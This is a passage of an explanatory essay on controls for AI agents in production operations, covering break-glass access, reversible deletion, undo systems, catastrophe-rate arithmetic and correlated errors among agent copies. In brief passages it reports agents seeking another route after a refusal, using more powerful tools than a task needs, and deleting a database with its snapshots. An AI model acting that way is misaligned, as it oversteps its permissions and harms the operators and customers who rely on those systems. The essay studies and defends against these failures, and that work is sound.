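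Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had the same difficulty during two outages in late 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November, and on 5 December it failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications behind it. Both times, a configuration change had reached data centres around the world almost at once. Cloudflare's own security systems then kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair, and some internal systems the staff depended on were also down. In November, customers who weren't already signed in couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had failed.

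Emergency access should be limited, but it can be limited too much. Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict it to the site reliability team, and would make one kind work only from "panic rooms", which are locations with extra physical security. Before the outages, Cloudflare had restricted its emergency routes to a handful of people and a few tools, which it later decided was too narrow. By May 2026 it had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. On 7 April it held a drill with more than 200 people.

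The two positions can be combined by letting more people open emergency access, provided that every use triggers an alert and the access ends after a set time. Cloudflare doesn't report how long the drill's participants took to get in, which would have helped show how well the new routes worked.

Emergency access can also involve a second person. For an urgent rollback that no existing tool supports, Barrett and colleagues suggest letting an administrator work through a restricted machine that connects only to the systems involved, with a colleague approving each command. During a serious outage the team is already awake, so most engineers can find someone to do this.

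Somebody should review each use of emergency access afterwards. Barrett and colleagues describe teams that go through the past week's uses at their regular meeting. If engineers keep using emergency access for the same job, the company should probably build a safer tool for it. Without this review, people can come to treat emergency access as an everyday shortcut.

A credential built to bypass every control would be far worse for an agent to find than the token at PocketOS, so nobody should keep one in a file or password store that an agent can read. A physical key that a person has to plug in is safer.

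### Should an agent ever hold break-glass access?

The best argument for giving an agent emergency access is that it could shorten an outage. If the approval service is down at 3 a.m. and Maya's agent has found the faulty release, waiting for her prolongs the outage by forty minutes. During Facebook's outage, people had to travel to the data centres and get inside. An agent already running on a machine there, with a local connection to the routers, might have restored the backbone sooner.

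An agent might also make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Engineers in an emergency are tired and under pressure, and they type commands they rarely use. An agent can read all the logs before it acts. A company that trusts tired engineers with emergency access needs some reason to refuse it to an agent.

Emergency access is risky for an agent because the evidence it depends on is worst during an emergency. At Facebook, the fault that caused the outage also disabled the tools for investigating it. An agent that gets errors from half its tools may draw the wrong conclusion, and Yang and colleagues found that even temporary errors made agents more likely to use tools with more power than the task required. Wrong conclusions also do the most damage during emergency access, because the usual checks are off.

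The repair itself can also be dangerous. Facebook's engineers knew from their drills that they had to restore the load slowly. An agent with the right diagnosis and unlimited access could have turned everything on at once.

Emergency access also relies on its holders' reluctance to use it. An engineer who uses it knows that colleagues will ask about it at the next meeting. The prospect of those questions may not restrain an agent at all. An ordinary refusal may be enough to start it looking for another way in, as happened at PocketOS.

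The argument from speed is also weaker than it appears. An agent usually needs a network connection to its language model, an identity service that issues its tokens, and working tools. In an outage like Facebook's, it would probably have been cut off along with everyone else. A company could prevent this by running a model inside every data centre, but it would be paying for a system that has almost unlimited access and is rarely used.

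Agents are most useful in smaller outages, where most systems still work and bypassing every control is rarely necessary. So an agent shouldn't have its own break-glass access. It can still save a lot of time in other ways.

### Repairs that an agent prepares and a person releases

The simplest arrangement extends the one in Google Cloud's walkthrough. Engineers write and rehearse a set of repairs in advance, such as restarting a service or rolling back the last release. During an outage, the agent finds the probable cause, chooses a repair, fills in the details and does a dry run. A person then decides whether to approve the repair.

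This removes most of Maya's forty minutes if she doesn't have to get to a computer. Barrett and colleagues describe a check in which an engineer confirms a very risky request on a separately secured phone. With a similar check, Maya could read a proposal such as "roll back checkout to yesterday's release, 12 servers, no data changes" in bed and approve it within a few minutes. She would be half asleep, which is a reason to keep the proposal short and to offer only repairs that colleagues reviewed while fully awake.

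If the approver doesn't answer, the rule can depend on whether the repair is reversible. The company might let the agent roll back a release after five minutes of silence, because someone can reverse that in the morning, but the company should never treat silence as permission to delete something.

When no rehearsed repair fits a fault, a person can declare an emergency and give the agent access to only the affected systems for, say, 30 minutes, with somebody approving each command. This is slower than letting the agent work alone. But a serious outage involves far fewer commands than a day of coding, so the approver is less likely to fall into the habit that Anthropic's testers showed after 50 prompts.

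A company can use drills to decide when to relax these rules, by including the agent and recording how often engineers would have been right to approve the repair it proposed. Even 200 correct proposals in a row would only suggest, with about 95% confidence, that the agent is wrong less than 1.5% of the time in situations like those. Drills also cover only the failures that somebody thought to rehearse, and Facebook hadn't rehearsed losing its backbone.

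## The case for making every operation reversible by default

Roles, expiring tokens and approvals are meant to stop a bad command before it runs. After one of its engineers deleted the production database in 2017, the software hosting company GitLab aimed mainly to improve recovery, and also to make it clearer which server an engineer is working on, "instead of preventing production engineers from running certain commands" (*Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, 2017). A safer delete command would protect only against someone deleting the wrong directory, whereas a working backup also protects against a corrupted disk.

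This is attractive for a company with AI agents because nobody has to predict which command an agent will get wrong.

### The GitLab outage of 31 January 2017

GitLab.com ran on one main database server, the primary, which continuously sent its changes to a standby copy, the secondary. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load put the secondary so far behind that the primary had discarded changes the secondary still needed. GitLab suspected spam, but part of the load came from another unintended deletion. A background job was trying to remove a GitLab employee's data because a troll had reported the employee for abuse and staff had overlooked whose account it was.

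To repair the secondary, engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything again from the primary. The copying program hung without showing a reason. It was waiting for the primary, which is normal, but GitLab's written procedures didn't cover this. At about 11:30 p.m. UTC, an engineer guessed that files left over from earlier attempts were in the way and decided to wipe the secondary's directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing, but the command had already deleted about 300 GB.

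GitLab had several copies of the data, at least on paper:

| Copy | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| The secondary server | They had already wiped it. |
| Daily export to Amazon S3 | The storage was empty. The export program was too old for the database and failed every time, and the mail server rejected the error messages. |
| Azure disk snapshots | GitLab had never turned them on for the database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough. |
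| Daily snapshot for staging | It worked, but it was almost 24 hours old. |
| Extra snapshot for staging | It worked and was about six hours old. |

The extra snapshot existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test that afternoon. It was on the cheap, slow disks that GitLab used for staging, so copying it back took around 18 hours. The site was working normally again at about 6 p.m. on 1 February.

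Users lost everything they had added to the database between 5:20 p.m. and about 11:30 p.m. GitLab estimates the loss at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Code repositories and wikis survived because GitLab stored them separately, and it later used the repositories to recreate some of the lost projects in a basic form.

The GitLab outage is evidence against relying on recovery, at least as the company practised it then. Nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them. If the engineer hadn't planned a load test, GitLab would have lost nearly a day of data instead of six hours.

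### The Atlassian deletion of April 2022

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, had much better backups than GitLab, but it took far longer to recover.

Atlassian (2022) explains in its review of the outage that it wanted to remove an old app, Insight, from its customers' sites. One team requested the deletion and another ran it with an existing script. The first team supplied the identifiers of the sites instead of the identifiers of the app on each site. The deletion API accepted both kinds and gave no warning about whether it was deleting an app or a site.

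Peer reviewers had checked which part of the API the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. A test in staging couldn't reveal the mistake because those identifiers didn't exist there. The first production run correctly removed the app from 30 sites because its list dated from before the mix-up. The next run used the wrong list and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers between 7:38 and 8:01 a.m. UTC on 5 April. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alert because the sites had gone through the standard deletion process.

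An obedient AI agent given that list would have done the same. It would have had permission to delete, a reviewed procedure and a record of 30 successful deletions. A more inquisitive agent might have looked up one of the identifiers first and found that it referred to a whole site, but a company can't count on that.

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days and regularly tested them. It could restore a single site or restore all its customers to a new environment. But it had no ready way to restore several hundred customers out of more than 200,000, because each database held many customers' data. Rolling back a whole database would have erased the recent work of the other customers in it, so staff had to extract each deleted site's data separately.

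Atlassian's first restoration method created a new site for each deleted one. Each new site had a new identifier, but many systems had stored the old one, so engineers had to update large amounts of data and coordinate with third-party app developers. The method had about 70 steps and took 48 hours for each batch of sites. Atlassian calculated that restoring everyone this way would take three weeks.

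On 9 April, engineers proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers, which removed more than half of the restoration steps. The new method took about 12 hours per site, but engineers could restore many sites at once, and they used it to recover 771 of the 883 sites between 14 and 17 April. Many customers couldn't report the problem in the usual way because the support form required a valid site address and theirs no longer existed. The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators.

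Atlassian restored the last customers' sites on 18 April, up to 14 days after they went down. It said that no customer lost more than five minutes of data.

Companies set separate targets for these two kinds of loss. A recovery point objective limits how much recent data a company may lose, and a recovery time objective limits how long restoration may take. Atlassian met its one-hour recovery point objective but missed its recovery time objective. The deletion took 23 minutes and the recovery took about 13 days, more than 800 times as long, even though almost all of the data was safe throughout.

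### How to keep a change reversible

The simplest method is soft delete, in which the system only marks a record as deleted, and removing the mark restores it. The record keeps its identifier and its links to other records, so engineers don't have to rebuild them, as Atlassian's spent days doing. But a customer's site may be spread over many databases, and soft delete works only if all of them handle the mark correctly.

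Delayed deletion suspends a whole resource, such as a disk or a customer's site, and schedules its permanent deletion for later. Users lose access at once, so somebody is likely to complain while recovery is still easy.

The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be long enough for somebody to notice the mistake. If Maya's agent deletes a disk at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday at 5 p.m., before most of her colleagues are back at work. If only a monthly report uses the disk, even 14 days may be too short. A delay of five or six weeks would cover the report, although the company would pay for the storage in the meantime.

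Soft and delayed deletion don't help if an agent overwrites data. If an agent sets the price of every concert ticket to zero, the old prices are gone unless the company uses versioned storage, which keeps earlier versions. Databases often do this through point-in-time recovery, which keeps a full copy of the data and a log of every later change. To undo a mistake, the system loads the copy and replays the log until just before the mistake.

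GitLab wasn't archiving its database's write-ahead log in 2017. With an archive, the secondary database could probably have caught up by itself, so nobody would have needed to wipe its data directory. Even after an engineer deleted the primary's data by mistake, the archive and a working full backup could have reduced the loss from six hours of data to a few minutes or less.

Backups also need to be protected from whatever destroys the original. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups whenever a customer deleted the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default and for up to 60 days on request. But the caller can set the period to zero, so an agent trying to clean up could still delete the cluster and its backups in one command.

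Separate credentials prevent agents and operators from deleting backups. A backup program uses its own account to copy data out of production, and production credentials can't delete those copies or shorten how long the company keeps them. PocketOS's visible backups had no such protection and disappeared with the volume.

A nightly backup can be a day old when something goes wrong. A system can avoid losing that day's work by saving its current state just before each dangerous change. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a 2026 update in which the company began automatically taking a snapshot whenever a customer deletes a certain kind of disk. It deletes the snapshots later. This protects recent work without anyone having to remember to back it up.

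Finally, the company has to test its rollback. A useful test restores as much data as a real accident could destroy, on the equipment the company would use for a real recovery, and measures how long this takes. GitLab would have discovered from such a test that its backup storage was empty and its disks were slow. Atlassian tested its backups, but it hadn't practised restoring hundreds of sites while other customers kept using the same databases.

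### What Atlassian and Railway changed

After the outage, Atlassian promised to block any deletion of customer data that hadn't first been soft-deleted. It also promised to test restoration before each such deletion and to try new deletion procedures on its own sites first.

Some months later, Atlassian reported that it had designed soft and delayed deletion for sites and had started building both. It had also reduced the number of services that could delete a site. In its next update, Atlassian announced an upcoming control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. During that time, administrators would see a warning and could ask for the site back.

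Atlassian's recovery drills fell behind schedule. The company had planned to simulate a deletion on the scale of the April accident in the last quarter of 2022. In its next update, it instead described a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a disaster, and scheduled the hands-on restoration of fake sites for the following quarter. Atlassian had strong reasons to hurry, so making a large existing system reversible will probably take other companies many months too.

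Railway moved faster because its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Until the PocketOS accident, however, deletion through the API was immediate. Abdelwahab writes that Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API and also began delaying the deletion of backups. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway added that it was separating backups from volumes so that deleting one wouldn't delete the other.

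The website had protected people, but agents mostly use the API. The system that carries out the deletion therefore has to make it reversible by default, however the request arrives.

Railway's restore procedure is also mostly reversible. According to Railway's documentation, a restore puts the backup on a new volume, keeps the old volume and waits for the user to review the change. But restoring a backup removes any newer backups. An agent that chose the wrong backup during an outage could destroy a better, newer one, so restoring a backup calls for as much caution as deleting one.

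### Undo for operators

Restoring a backup loses everything users did after the backup was made. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that avoids this loss.

Their system takes regular snapshots of the server's storage. A separate program sits between users and the server and records what each user asked for, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one". Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly at noon, and the server discards good mail until 3 p.m. The operator can then fix it in three steps:

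1. Rewind: the system returns all its storage to noon.
2. Repair: the operator corrects the filter, or makes any other change.
3. Replay: the system repeats three hours of users' requests, this time with the correct filter.

The third step brings back messages that arrived after noon, which an ordinary backup would lose. A system like this might have recovered much of the six hours of work that GitLab's users lost, though GitLab would have needed a version built for projects and comments instead of email.

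In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took just under ten minutes. The storage equipment could rewind in eight seconds, but that rewind couldn't be undone. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests arrived at peak load, so six hours of peak traffic would take roughly four and a half hours to replay. Brown and Patterson hadn't yet tested whether real operators made good use of the system.

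Replay can also change what people have already seen. If a message that someone has read disappears during replay, the system leaves a note in the mailbox explaining why. If the server can't deliver a message, it immediately notifies the sender that it will keep trying, but it waits about four hours before sending a final failure notice. An operator who fixes the server within that time can still deliver the message.

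### Undo for AI agents

*GoEX* (2024) applied a similar idea to language models. It proposed letting a model act first, so that the user could check the result and roll it back if it was wrong. This has an advantage over approving commands in advance, since a bad result can be easier to recognise than a bad command. For the remaining risk, it proposed limiting the damage an action could do.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undo into a group of agents that repair cloud systems. One agent finds a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries a repair, and a fourth can undo the repair. They measure how badly the system is doing with a severity score:

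severity = w₁ × (number of alerts) + w₂ × (number of broken service commitments) + w₃ × (number of unhealthy machines),

where the weights *w* are positive numbers. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. A repair then works as follows:

1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other agent can change anything.
2. The system records the current state and its severity.
3. The agent runs up to 20 commands. The system saves the earlier state of each thing the agent changes, with the latest change on top of the pile.
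4. The system measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
5. If the severity has risen, the undo agent works down the pile, reversing the latest change first. The repair agent can then try something else.

In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 15. The agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again, and the severity rises to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15. In another example, a good upgrade takes the severity from 15 to 22 before it falls to 11. If the system had undone the upgrade at the first sign of trouble, it would have prevented a successful repair. (The paper calls the severity during a repair "hidden", but it is hidden only from the other agents, and customers might well notice it.)

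The system blocks commands it can't undo, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup disk instead.

Using GPT-4o, the agents solved nine of 13 simulated repair problems when they could undo a failed repair and try again. They solved three when they could retry but not undo, and two when they had only one attempt. Undo helped because a failed repair often left the system harder to fix, and the agents could restore the original fault before trying again. Runs with undo and retries took about 13 and a half minutes on average, compared with a little over a minute for a single attempt.

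This is encouraging, but 13 problems are very few and the model is from 2024. On a second set of 18 problems, the agents solved half, but in eight problems they relied on the simulated fault disappearing when they restarted the broken component. Chen and colleagues admit that restarting may not fix real faults.

The severity score is also a weak guide to deletions. Atlassian's monitoring did not detect the deletion of 883 sites, so a score based on it might not have changed, in which case the system would not have undone the deletions. It also would not undo the deletion of a disk that isn't needed until the end of the month. The method suits repairs, where success means that alerts stop, better than clean-up work, where a mistake may cause no alert.

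More recent systems try to preserve what an agent has learned. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and the system it was changing, but keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something different. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. There is also little evidence from real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found only one production study of agent applications, not counting agents that operate clouds.

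### When undoing one change destroys another

The lock in Chen and colleagues' system stops other agents from making changes during a repair, but it can't stop customers from buying tickets. If Maya's agent makes a mistake at noon and she restores the noon snapshot at 2 p.m., she also erases two hours of sales.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tested this problem on small simulated tasks in which an agent had to undo one change and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it erased the later change. Saving and restoring only the values the first change touched worked in all 300 tasks when the later change affected a different part of the system, and in 159 when both changes affected the same part. The paper's own method, which uses a language model to write a recovery program, did somewhat worse than these narrow snapshots.

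In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) similarly found that restoring a saved text file erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions preserved those edits if they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

So a company should save the old state of each record an agent changes, as well as making full backups. At Maya's company, that could be a list of the 300 reservations the agent marked as expired, with their previous status. She could reverse those changes without touching any sale made since, and would only have to examine reservations that somebody had edited again.

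Undo is also difficult when the connection fails after the agent sends a command but before the reply arrives. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the agent's software then can't tell whether there is anything to undo, and suggests that the receiving system should offer a way to check the outcome or repeat the request safely. *UndoBench* (2026), which tested mainly two small models, found that agents facing this uncertainty often caused serious duplicate effects.

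Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also cause duplicate actions. An agent that has refunded a customer and then returns to a checkpoint from before the refund may refund the customer again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this can happen unless the system records which actions have already had outside effects. One remedy is to give each request a unique number and have the payment system ignore any request whose number it has already processed. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside systems label everything belonging to one task so they can reverse all of it together.

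### What nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have saved the complete earlier state, whoever wants to restore it must already have permission to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

Many mistakes fail the third condition. If Maya's agent publishes a list of customers, she can take the page down, but she can't make people forget it or delete their copies. If the agent cancels a concert by mistake and reinstates it an hour later, the booking system may be exactly as it was, but some ticket holders will have cancelled their hotel bookings.

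Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 do more than read data. They judged that the effects of 31 of these, about 15%, could be undone exactly, and put 115, or 57%, in the class that is hardest to reverse, which includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders. These are draft ratings made with the help of AI. One author reviewed 148 of them, agreeing with 75 and rating 67 as harder to reverse, though he mostly approved an AI's suggestions in batches. The exact shares are therefore doubtful, but fully reversible tools seem to be a small minority.

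Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 1,209 harmless agent sessions weakens the hope that undo could replace most approvals. A system that considered reversibility would have asked for approval on 1,904 of the 8,761 calls, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Most calls would have gone ahead under either rule, but considering reversibility didn't reduce the number of approvals.

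The best way to handle messages is to delay sending them. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back a confirmation email, so the email should go out last, once everything else is settled. As a related precaution, GitLab removed webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, from the database copies it made for staging, so that a test couldn't send real ones by accident.

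Reversing an operation also doesn't recover the time lost before it is undone. Amazon could bring S3's servers back after a typing mistake took them offline in 2017, but the restart took hours. Some of Atlassian's customers worked for two weeks without their project records before getting nearly all of them back. A car rental company or a hospital might suffer more from two weeks without its records than from permanently losing an afternoon's data.

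In many cases, privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also let people require a company to erase their personal data for good. A recovery period of a few weeks is probably compatible with that, but keeping every version forever isn't. So some program or person must be able to purge data, which means erasing the recoverable copy too.

Soft delete offers little protection if an agent can also purge the deleted data. The agent may have a seemingly sensible reason to purge, since deleted data still takes up space and somebody may have asked it to reduce storage costs. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Will Madden, 2026) mentions reports of an agent that deleted a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots.

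A company can avoid this by letting only one scheduled program purge data, and only after the data's recovery period has ended. Agents can mark data for deletion, but they can't run that program, change its settings or shorten the recovery period. A legal request that can't wait would need a second person's approval. Such requests should be rare enough for the approver to read each one carefully.

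*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also raises the concern that people may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect any mistake to be reversible. They might then notice a mistake too late to reverse it. A weekly list of everything due for permanent deletion, with the date each item was last used, would give Maya a reason to check. If `reports-test` were on it, she could ask the finance team whether their monthly report still needed the disk.

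## How speed and volume enter the rate of catastrophic commands

Even a good undo takes time, so it still matters how often a catastrophic command runs. Agents work faster than operators and send more commands. Whether that makes them more dangerous depends on whether we measure the chance that one command is catastrophic, the number of catastrophes a year, or the damage each one does before anyone can react. An agent can be more careful than Maya with every command and still cause more accidents in a year because it sends so many more.

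### A model with four terms

The expected number of catastrophes a year is

*N* × *r* × *e* × *m*,

where *N* is the number of commands issued in a year, *r* is the share of them that could be catastrophic given the sender's permissions, *e* is the chance that such a risky command is wrong, and *m* is the chance that no check stops a wrong one.

Suppose Maya types 1,500 production commands a year, and 1% of them, or 15, could be catastrophic. She gets one in 500 of those wrong, and the checks miss half of her errors. That gives 1,500 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.015 catastrophes a year, or about one every 67 years. All the figures for her company are invented.

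Her agent makes 400 calls a day, or 100,000 in a working year of 250 days, and six calls a day could be catastrophic. If it errs on risky calls at the same rate as she does, and the checks work equally well, the expected number of catastrophes is 100,000 × 0.015 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 1.5 a year. This is higher than her own expected number only because the agent runs 1,500 risky commands a year and she runs 15. Another 100,000 calls that only read data would double *N* and halve *r*, so the expected number would stay at 1.5.

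The controls act on different terms:

| Control | What it changes | Catastrophes a year (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own access | Nothing. *r* stays as high as the operator's role allows. | 1.5 |
| Permissions limited to the task | *r* falls, here from six risky calls a day to one. | 0.25 |
| Credentials that expire | *r* falls, but mainly for commands outside the task. | Somewhat under 1.5 |
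| Second-party approval | *m* falls, here from 50% to 10%. | 0.3 |
| Reversible operations | Each catastrophe does less damage. | 1.5 |

Because the terms multiply, narrow permissions and better approval together would reduce the rate to 0.05 catastrophes a year, or one in 20 years. None of these controls makes the agent less likely to be wrong, which takes a better model, clearer instructions or better information.

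Real controls may achieve less. Czapiński and Wolafka estimated from a sample of postmortems that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages in its scope. At Google's size, even that saved much more than the project cost.

Real values for the terms are hard to find. The closest for *r* is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, about three of the agent's 400 daily calls would be irreversible. But Claude classified the calls, sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the rate for an operations agent could be very different. Anthropic also found that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but that figure doesn't show how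 often the person would catch an error.

Incident counts don't help much either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records about fully autonomous ones involved real harm, compared with 8% for those that needed approval. This difference doesn't measure the effect of approval, because the group with approval contained only two records of attacks or accidents in the field, and the rest were mostly weaknesses that researchers had reported or demonstrated. Kumar and colleagues stress that the registry also doesn't count the runs that ended well.

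### Google's example of 14 and 1,400 engineers

Czapiński and Wolafka use a simpler calculation to explain why so many people with direct access to production worried Google. They assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that leads to a major outage, and that one service needs 14 engineers. A company with 100 services then has 1,400. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one major outage among *n* engineers is

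1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If each engineer independently has a 0.1% chance of running a catastrophic command, the chance that at least one does is about 1.4% for 14 engineers and 75% for 1,400, although no engineer has become more careless. The 0.1% is an assumption, and Czapiński and Wolafka don't say what period it covers.

The chance of at least one outage rises about 54-fold here, while the expected number of outages rises 100-fold, from 0.014 to 1.4. The chance rises less because it can't exceed 100%. With 14,000 engineers, at least one outage would be almost certain, and the expected number would be 14. The expected number is the better measure for anyone who sends a lot of commands.

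One agent can take the place of all those engineers. If each of its risky calls had a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance that Maya's agent had caused at least one would pass 1.4% on its third working day and 75% on its 234th.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to the steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. It mistakenly claims that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the chance of at least one harmful action. At 0.1% per step, the chance is 0.996% after ten steps and 1.981% after twenty, which is slightly less than double. Doubling the steps can more than double the chance only if later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones, for example because the agent has lost track of its task.

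### How careful must an agent be to break even?

An agent that issues 100 times as many risky commands as a person will cause more catastrophes in total unless its error rate per command is at most one hundredth of the person's. Maya gets one risky command in 500 wrong, so her agent must get at most one in 50,000 wrong.

This assumes that the checks catch the same share of Maya's errors as of the agent's. If approvers were as alert to Maya's commands as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, but only as alert to the agent's commands as those testers were after 50 prompts, the agent would need an error rate of one in 57,000. Tired approvers make the target harder to meet, but volume matters far more. Narrower permissions help a lot. If the agent could send only one risky call a day, it would need to be about 17 times as accurate as Maya instead of 100 times.

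The rule can be too strict. An agent that takes over Maya's 15 risky commands adds no new ones, so it only has to be as reliable as she is. And if the extra 1,485 commands do useful work, the company may accept some extra accidents, as an airline does when it adds flights. But customers can't buy tickets during an outage, so they will care about the total number of outages rather than the rate per command.

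A fair comparison also requires the agent and Maya to run similar commands. Google notes in a book on running its systems that the human error rate depends on the type of task. If the agent gets the routine deletions and Maya keeps the difficult ones, their error rates don't show which of them should have access.

Showing that an agent meets the target is harder still. To be about 95% confident that it errs less than once in 50,000 risky commands, the company would need to see 150,000 in a row without an error. At 1,500 a year, that would take a century. Small tests prove very little. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 runs without harm show only that the rate of harm is probably below 20%.

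*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial way around this. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even when the probability is well under 1%, and extrapolates from the riskiest prompts to a much larger set. It used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The tests covered dangerous chemistry and similar topics, not deletions, and used models that are now old. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for a company that needs to know whether to expect one catastrophe a year or one every ten years.

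### When copies of an agent share a mistake

The calculation for Google's engineers assumes that they make mistakes independently of one another. Copies of a language model have the same training and often the same instructions, so a situation that misleads one may mislead them all. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes this point about agents that replace people, although it calls such risks mostly theoretical so far.

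In an invented example, 100 copies of an agent each send one risky command on the same day, and each command has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| | Independent mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong commands | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 0.1% |

When agents share the same mistakes, the average number of accidents stays the same and days with any accident become much rarer, but each accident happens everywhere at once. This can raise the expected damage, because companies rely on their systems not failing together. Suppose a company keeps copies of its database in three regions, each managed by a separate agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying its copy on a given day. The chance of losing all three copies on the same day is one in a billion if the agents' mistakes are independent,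 but 1 in 1,000 if they are fully shared.

Real agents will be somewhere in between. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model answer the same factual questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Ten forecasters with that correlation are worth

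10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

independent ones, and going up to 40 copies hardly changed this. The copies were all right or all wrong far more often than chance would predict. Different models did better, with a correlation of 0.40, but were still far from independent. The questions tested common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations, and nobody was running commands.

Agents' mistakes also seem to depend more on the situation than on luck. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported agent accidents as tests and ran 15 of them another 30 times each with one model. Every test that had led to harm before did so again at least once, and none of the others did. An average error rate of 0.1% could therefore mean a small risk in every situation, or a large risk in a few situations that the agent rarely meets. In the second case, the right-hand column of the table roughly describes 100 copies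 running in the same situation.

Shared mistakes also affect *m* if a second model checks the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting the companies behind a set of models may overstate how independent the models are.

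A company should measure a checker's miss rate on the wrong commands its own agent writes. If the checker misses 10% of all wrong commands but 40% of that agent's, the agent will cause four times as many catastrophes as the company would expect from the general rate.

Human operators can also make the same mistake as each other, for example when they all follow the same faulty procedure. With both agents and human operators, it helps to act in one place first. If the agent in the first region makes a bad change, the company can stop the agents in the other two regions before they repeat it.

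### Does a mistake have to be fixed only once?

An advantage of a shared fault is that one repair fixes every copy. Google makes this argument for ordinary automation in its chapter on the subject, writing that a platform "centralizes mistakes" and that a bug fixed in the code is fixed "once and forever".

The chapter also contains evidence against its own claim. Automation that worked can stop working when the systems around it change, and at one time Google's systems for setting up new clusters had over a thousand changes a day. In one case, engineers had left the first disk unused on some machines to reduce delays. A year later, an automatic process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up, and immediately wiped a database cluster holding several petabytes. Google had live copies elsewhere, so it didn't lose the data.

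*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes two more accidents at Google. In the first, an engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure, but a faulty query sent every machine in Google's content delivery network. The clean-up took two days. In the second, a change in the underlying data made a script for retiring old switches match all the machines that distributed incoming traffic. Those machines kept working only because the notice of their retirement never reached them. Fixing the first query would not have prevented the second accident, but a limit on how many machines any program can take out of service guards against both kinds, so Google built one central service to enforce such limits.

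For a language model, the claim depends on where the company makes the fix. A new database rule that rejects updates without a condition works the same whichever model or program sends them. A fix inside the model is less dependable because a language model lacks the determinism that Papapanagiotou and colleagues attribute to traditional automation. After each tool's output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm fell to 2% of runs, while a note of equal length that didn't mention the hazard left it at 83% to 98%. The warning helped a lot, but a repaired program would have reduced the harm to zero.

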